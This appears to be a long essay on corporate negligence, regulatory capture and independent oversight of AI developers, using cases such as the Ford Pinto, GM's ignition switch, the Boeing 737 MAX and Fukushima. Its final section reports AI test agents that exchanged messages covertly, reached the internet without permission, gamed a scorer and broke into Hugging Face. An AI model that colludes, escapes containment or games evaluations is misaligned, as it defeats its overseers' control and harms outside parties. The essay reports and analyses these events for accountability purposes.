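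The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann went further in 1999, finding no point at which anyone at Ford knowingly decided to sell an unsafe car. They argued that engineers had followed ordinary industry practice at a time when there was not yet a federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated Ford's recalls in the early 1970s, later wrote that he had seen early reports of Pinto fires and voted against a recall. He had not felt at the time that he was making a moral decision, and he owned a Pinto himself.

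But correcting the story of the memo does not clear Ford. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages of $3.5 million against the company. The judges described crash tests in which the tank had failed at fairly low speeds, and inexpensive changes that would have made the car safer. They also cited a separate 1971 document in which Ford staff recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protection to fuel tanks. The court found evidence of "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". In a separate case in 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a Pinto.

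The judges and the sociologists were partly answering different questions. Lee and Ermann asked how the decisions looked to the people making them, while the court asked whether Ford had consciously disregarded people's safety. An organization can consciously disregard safety through a series of meetings in which everyone thinks they are following normal practice. Ford's managers had test results and a cheap remedy, so they were at least negligent, and those who understood the results were probably reckless. There is weaker evidence that they expected particular deaths and accepted them.

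### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could switch off the engine and disable the airbags. GM eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the defect, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Some people at GM had known about parts of the problem for more than a decade. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 although it did not meet GM's own specification, and called it "the switch from hell" in an email. By 2005 other engineers knew that cars were stalling, but they classified this as an inconvenience to customers because drivers could still steer and brake. They did not realize that the airbags would fail too. GM closed one inquiry into the stalls partly because every solution was too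 expensive. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a better switch without changing the part number, which confused investigators for years. A Wisconsin police officer linked the switch to the airbags in a 2007 crash report. GM had a copy, but its engineers still did not make the connection.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2014 report describes committees that passed the problem around without anyone taking responsibility for it. Employees told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. He found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost. These findings fit Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organization much better than the amoral calculator. But GM paid for the report, which Senator Richard Blumenthal called "the best report money can buy", and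 Valukas's law firm had worked for the company before.

The finding about cost also depends on how the engineers classified the problem. They rejected repairs because of the expense, but they had already decided that stalling was not a safety problem, so they did not treat the rejection as a safety decision. If nobody in an organization checks whether a fault endangers lives, the organization can reject repairs over cost without ever weighing lives against money.

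GM's conduct also got worse once people understood the defect. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM paid $900 million and admitted that some employees had known by spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and that the company had not told regulators until February 2014. By then, admitting the problem meant recalling millions of cars and explaining years of delay. An AI company that neglected to look for a danger before release could be similarly tempted to delay disclosing one it found later, because it would have customers and contracts to protect and perhaps deaths to answer for.

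### Executives who know the odds

Ignorance was a large part of GM's explanation for most of those years. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that the leaders of AI companies cannot plead ignorance. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has given odds of 10 to 25 percent. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

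Häggström asks us to imagine a taxi driver who wants your permission to jump a bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse. He thinks an AI company has an even stronger obligation to hold back, because the possible loss is much greater, nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds, and the driver, unlike the company, asked his passengers. His example was the decision whether to release GPT-5, and OpenAI released it the day after the date on his essay. We cannot judge whether that decision was reasonable from the lack of a disaster since then, just as a successful jump would not vindicate the driver.

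A defender of the companies could say that the taxi saves only five minutes, while AI might cure diseases or protect humanity from other dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has made a version of this argument, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction someone would accept for the benefits of advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. On this view, an executive could foresee a possible catastrophe and still be justified in going ahead.

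Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but says that current risks are far above it and that developers have to show otherwise before they release a system. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model had an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, the cumulative risk would pass 50 percent at the 35th release. Companies would reach 35 releases quickly, since each releases several models a year.

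He wants developers to have collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He does not think they need the informed consent that a doctor needs from a patient, because no large engineering project could go ahead if everyone on Earth had a veto. An executive who was right about the odds and the benefits would still lack collective consent.

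Häggström makes a strong case that these leaders know about the danger, but knowing about it does not by itself amount to willful indifference. Amodei's odds refer to the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies and governments do with it, not to the next version of Claude. Volkswagen's supervisors knew which software was in which cars and what it did. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be an executive who knew that a particular model had failed a particular test and released it anyway. The public warnings about extinction could be a sign of concern, since an indifferent executive would have reason to keep quiet, but they could also be a way to make the product sound powerful.

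Häggström suggests four reasons why these leaders carry on. They may think that someone else will build the technology if they do not, that humanity will be better off if their company gets there first, or that they can solve the technical problem in time. They may also be responding to short-term commercial incentives. Only this last reason is close to amoral calculation. Wanting to get there first for humanity's sake is more like the principled disagreement of a political citizen, and overconfidence in one's own engineers is closer to incompetence. Häggström thinks all four contribute, and adds that explaining a company's behavior does not excuse it.

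### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four nonprofits made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies do not fully understand their systems, know that they have "no reliable method to control" them, and are making them more capable anyway. It lists recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The nonprofits also claim the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

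Much of the nonprofits' evidence that the companies know about the danger comes from statements by the companies and their leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also quote Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also say that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

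Some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman's sounds like a joke, and Musk's is from 2014, before either of them ran an AI company. Anthropic's statement is recent and specific, but it comes from a document in which companies have to list the risks to investors, and their lawyers have good reason to include the worst ones. The statements make it very hard for these companies to claim that they had never heard of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies know they cannot control their systems. The nonprofits would need internal test results and emails, like the ones that exposed Volkswagen and GM, to support that allegation.

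The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They say that five practices are unlawful, including developing AI that improves itself and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. No court had ruled on the claims when these reports appeared. Even a victory would not settle whether the companies are indifferent, because California's unfair competition law does not require proof that a company intended harm.

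### "If we don't, someone else will"

Defenders of AI companies usually argue that one company cannot stop the technology by abandoning it, because its rivals would continue and some of them might care less about safety. A careful company at the front, they say, can use its lead to do safety research, show others which precautions are practical, and advise governments. On this view, an executive who believes there is a serious risk of catastrophe might still reduce the total risk by going ahead.

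Many of the industry's founders seem to have believed something like this. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each group could sincerely claim to offer a safer alternative, though they could not all be the most careful, and together they created a race among four companies.

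Whether a careful company lowers the risk depends on how its rivals react. Suppose that without it, a less careful company would build superintelligence first, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If the careful company built it first, the chance would be 20 percent, and by competing it has a 40 percent chance of being first. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls from 30 to 26 percent. But competition may also make the rival hurry. If this raises the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe to 40 percent, the total risk becomes 32 percent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, but an executive who relies on the defense needs some reason to think that competing lowers the actual risk.

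The defense also depends on the assumption that rivals would soon replace a company that stopped. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. This makes it harder to argue that competition prevents a leading company from ever stopping. But OpenAI was under legal pressure and its rivals may have gained ground, so the pause doesn't show that a company can stop without losing much.

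Companies could also slow down together, which would remove much of the need for the defense. Häggström compares a company that goes ahead because others will to someone who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if they cooperated. The comparison may be too pessimistic. A company that really believes in the danger gains nothing from winning a race that kills everyone, so it would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the others would too. Its problem is then mostly whether it can trust them. Häggström similarly argues that China's leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do.

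Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some chief executives have spoken in favor of slowing development. But according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in two states have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies broke competition law when they agreed in public to "pace the frontier". A company worried about such suits has a reasonable excuse for not making private agreements with its rivals, but less excuse for opposing a law that would slow everyone equally.

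Outsiders can test a company's claim that it goes ahead only because of its rivals. If the claim is true, the company should welcome rules that bind it and its rivals alike, even if the rules cost it money. It should also become more cautious when it has a comfortable lead, and be able to say in advance what would make it stop. Lobbying to weaken such rules, or using every lead to get further ahead, would be strong evidence against the claim.

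The defense also justifies a company's place in the race much better than it justifies any particular shortcut. If a test takes two weeks and the nearest rival is six months behind, skipping the test does nothing to keep a less careful company from winning. It also makes the company less careful, which undermines its reason for taking part.

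## The view that markets, courts and regulators will enforce enough care

A company that cares nothing for other people's safety may still take precautions if it would otherwise lose customers, be sued or lose its license to operate. Optimists about AI therefore worry less about developers' motives. They expect AI to become safer in the way that trains, food and aircraft did, without anyone first improving the character of the companies that supply it.

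The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They give developers and the businesses that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think market forces will often give these companies enough reason to be careful, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. Their analysis excludes military AI.

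### Why they expect enough care

Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing the invention of a technology from its adoption. They think most of the danger comes from using AI, so a sudden advance in a laboratory matters less than how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies start to rely on it. They expect this to take decades where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

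Narayanan and Kapoor explain why organizations are slow to adopt complex models with the example of a tool that Epic, a software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is information that comes too late for a useful prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that complex models are hard to check and that organizations are right to be slow. But these hospitals had already adopted the tool when the problem came to light, so the case is also evidence that buyers do not always check.

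Narayanan and Kapoor also think an AI system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system with the wrong goal might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and point out that better AI also helps people detect it. Their confidence in markets therefore depends partly on the technical judgment that people can detect deception, because a good record gives customers little protection if a system can fake it.

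Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that competition always makes companies careful. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment companies all cut corners on safety to compete, because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger and often suffered the harm. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies stop competing in this way once regulation makes them pay for poor safety themselves. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. But regulators often act only after people have died. New York rewrote its factory safety laws after the Triangle shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 workers in 1911.

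### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed example. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had a reputation for caution. Cruise, which belonged to GM, expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. By the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Uber had sold its unit, Cruise was about to close, and Waymo led the industry. They believe safety was one reason for these outcomes.

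Cruise's decline began in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise did not clearly tell officials about the dragging. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

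The pedestrian was not a customer, but Cruise still suffered for harming her. It was clear which car had done it, and one state agency had the power to take the company's cars off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this process, but four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from the effects of money and experience. GM said it left the business because of cost and competition, and Waymo had started years before Cruise with backing from one of the world's richest companies.

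Waymo's later record mostly supports the optimists. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, so the regulator acted before anyone was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls did not yet have a fix, so even the industry's safety leader still needed outside supervision.

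The mileage also shows roughly how much experience people need before they can measure a rare harm. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three deaths. That much driving is enough to compare injuries, but hardly enough to compare deaths. Nobody could collect this kind of record for a disaster that people would not survive.

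### Harms that are harder to punish

Markets work less well when the harm falls on outsiders and is hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and contrast driverless cars with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm has been done by the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

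Courts can protect people who never bought the product, but the victims first have to show who hurt them. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a woman standing by the road. A person who lost money because an AI agent stole a password might never find out which company made the agent. Courts also act mainly after the harm, and the risk of an enormous bill does not always make companies careful enough. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP more than $65 billion.

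The optimists' argument is weaker for harm that happens before release. OpenAI was still evaluating the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so no customer had chosen them and no hospital or bank had tried them in a minor job first. AI companies are also the first users of their own models, and they can put a new model to work on their own research without waiting for the cautious buyers on whom Narayanan and Kapoor rely. Outside buyers are not always cautious either, and some already use the kind of easily misled AI agents that Rehberger described.

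Irreversible harm is the hardest case for this view. California could learn from Cruise's crash because the crash left the state, its courts and nearly all its road users unharmed. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that a very powerful company "might take down civilization with it" before it goes out of business. They see such concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and want to spread power more widely and make society better able to withstand failures. They also recognize that an AI agent might escape from an obscure company and copy itself, but argue that stronger defenses elsewhere, such as better security for power grids and computer networks, would limit the damage whatever the developer had done.

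Good defenses would make a developer's carelessness less dangerous, but somebody has to build them before the attack, and the organizations that need them often have little money or expertise. Hugging Face, a technology company with many AI specialists, did not keep the agents out. If defenses at power companies and hospitals are weaker, the developer's care matters more. The optimists can therefore rely on the market more for some harms than for others, and for the worst harms they need a regulator that acts early.

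### How to recognize a captured regulator

Regulators do not always act early, even when they know about a danger. One common explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Regulators can greatly help established companies, for example by keeping out competitors. When Stigler wrote, the American agency that licensed airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Each company gains a lot from such a favor, while each passenger loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile.

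Stigler was mostly explaining rules that companies want. In safety, companies more often want a rule weakened or removed, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain that people diagnose capture too easily. A regulator's failure does not prove it, and neither does an industry's satisfaction with a rule. They think anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

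1. Explain what the public interest required, in a way that other people can challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this change and did enough to cause a good part of it.

The last step is usually the hardest, because a regulator that fails to stop a dangerous practice may be favoring the industry, or it may have too few staff, know too little or lack the legal power to act. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it.

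### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus model, so it put larger engines on an old design instead of designing a new plane. It added software called MCAS to correct the way the plane handled. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control and let it rely on a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down until the plane crashed.

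The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking of a new plane on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported feeling possible undue pressure.

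Market demand made the planes more dangerous, even though the customers were experts on aircraft. Airlines did not want to pay for extra simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed any. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

Some evidence suggests that the FAA had become too close to Boeing. Its managers took Boeing's side against their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cable. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing also lobbied for a 2018 law that gave manufacturers a larger role in safety checks, which is the kind of deliberate effort that Carpenter and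 Moss look for. But that law cannot explain the MAX's approval, which came in 2017.

The FAA's ignorance explains much of the rest. In 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators found that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. They would have had little reason to do so if the agency had been willing to approve anything. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, and it grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

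If this was regulatory capture, it was the weak kind. The FAA had delegated safety work for decades, and from February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. An industry can have an excellent safety record while companies check their own work, but this seems to depend on a regulator that understands the work well enough to notice when the checks have failed.

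### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers and led to the largest marine oil spill in American history. Shortly before the explosion, workers misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling, had no rule requiring that test.

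The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, seems at first to have been captured by the oil industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff at one of its Louisiana offices had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill found that oil companies had spent years resisting a mandatory safety management program, which the MMS first proposed in 1991 and still had not required when the rig exploded in 2010.

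But the gifts went to a different office from the one that handled BP's well, so they are evidence about the agency's culture more than about this accident. The agency was also badly short of staff, with 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Almost half of the inspectors in one survey said they had not received enough training. The agency's legal powers were weak too. It could fine a company at most $35,000 a day for each violation, while a deepwater rig could cost about $1 million a day to run.

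Politicians had caused several of these problems. The MMS both collected oil companies' payments to the government and checked their safety, and presidents and members of Congress from both parties wanted the money. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency was largely following the priorities of elected politicians, at a time when much of the public also wanted more drilling. The industry's resistance to the safety program is fairly good evidence for Carpenter and Moss's third step, but it is harder to show that the industry, rather than the government's wish for revenue, caused most of the agency's weakness.

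### Fukushima

The strongest evidence of regulatory capture comes from Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A Japanese parliamentary commission reported in 2012 that the accident resulted from "collusion" between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

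The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut all power to the plant. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to. In the early 1990s, another safety body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and had asked the power companies to help explain why they did not need to. The commission also described how the companies worked to delay or weaken new rules. This comes close to meeting all of Carpenter and Moss's conditions.

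Even here, capture was only part of the problem. The commission thought the regulators' lack of expertise had made them easy to capture, because they depended on the companies for knowledge. Japanese law did not let the regulator force existing plants to meet new safety standards, so it often had to ask for voluntary improvements. The regulator also knew of measures that American plants had adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to cope with a sudden loss of power, but it never told TEPCO about them. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident. Industry pressure does not obviously explain why the regulator failed to share them.

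These three regulators are famous because they failed, so their cases do not show how often regulators fail. They do suggest that an industry can gain influence through its technical knowledge as well as through money and gifts, since all three agencies needed companies to explain the technology. AI regulators will probably depend on companies in the same way, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

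### What the law requires of AI developers

It is hard to tell whether AI regulators have been captured, because few of them have much power. California and the European Union require the largest developers to assess risks and disclose information. Unlike the FAA with new airliners, they do not require a license for a new general-purpose AI model.

| | Main duties | Largest penalty | Can officials take a model off the market? |
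|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in effect since January 2026) | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | SB 53 gives them no such power |
| European Union (AI Act duties for general-purpose models, in effect since August 2025) | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce their risks, secure them, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under powers that began in August 2026 |
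| US federal government | Mostly voluntary pledges, plus general laws such as the ban on deceiving consumers | Depends on the law | There is no license to suspend |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that ignored its published safety plan would be breaking the law, where before it might only have been embarrassed. But the law sets no limit on how much risk a developer may take, so a company can probably comply by following a weak plan. The full set of duties applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The fine alone is therefore a weak threat, much like the fines available to the MMS.

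The European Union's rules are closer to the threat that worked on Cruise, because the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. They are less useful for harm that occurs before release, since the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. California's law covers some risks from a company's internal use of its models, but most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death, injury or a much larger catastrophe. A company might not have to report a break-in by test agents that hurt nobody, unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

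At the federal level, companies have made promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including one to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but a company can interpret these promises in its own favor. Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

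California also provides a test of what counts as capture. In 2024 its legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and worked to defeat it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But some academics without a stake in those companies also opposed it, and Newsom objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic who called the veto capture would have to defend SB 1047 as the better policy and then show that lobbying, more than these other objections, had caused the veto.

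### On what terms outsiders can look inside

Because AI developers have so few binding duties, much of the independent checking of their work depends on agreements they choose to make. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote of one such agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, "No one was forcing OpenAI to do anything." The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behavior in advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

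In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further, and compared the plan to how some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the next month that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives some of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

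These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. The reviewers also worked only from the company's own risk report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it does not show how a company with a veto would treat a more damaging one.

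The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier.

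Anthropic's reason could be a good one, since anyone who worries about a race between AI companies should not want them to learn one another's methods. But the same redactions would also protect Anthropic's business, and readers cannot separate the two motives. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to describe how much METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it contains.

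Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot program that followed as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a particular task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

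Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

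Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule could prevent rumors and misunderstandings from being published as fact. But to tell negligence from honest error, an investigator often needs to know who gave a warning and who heard it, and employees may be the only people who can say. Engineers' accounts of the night before the *Challenger* launch were among the most important evidence in that case, but under a rule like Apollo's, their employer, Morton Thiokol, could have declined to confirm them.

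Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome OpenAI's program, but says it does not fulfill Altman's promise. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

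Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published account of the November redactions drew attention to what outsiders could not see, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is much harder to answer.

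The comparison with banks also fails here. The law gives bank supervisors their powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them when it dislikes their findings. Even those powers are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

Bank supervisors at least have established rules to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that AI evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence, so that researchers can debate it and work out what the standards should be. Researchers will find this harder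 when a company removes most of the evidence its evaluators found useful.

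## How AI developers have behaved so far

In 2026, AI systems that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing broke into the computers of outside companies. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, but they give some idea of how developers behave when a system pursues its task by means nobody approved. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a strong interest in looking careful, have published long accounts of their own cases. Lawsuits describe some of the same events much more harshly, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

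### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

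The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was going on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, KQED reports. But people at OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble since late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day give this sequence:

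| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | An alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
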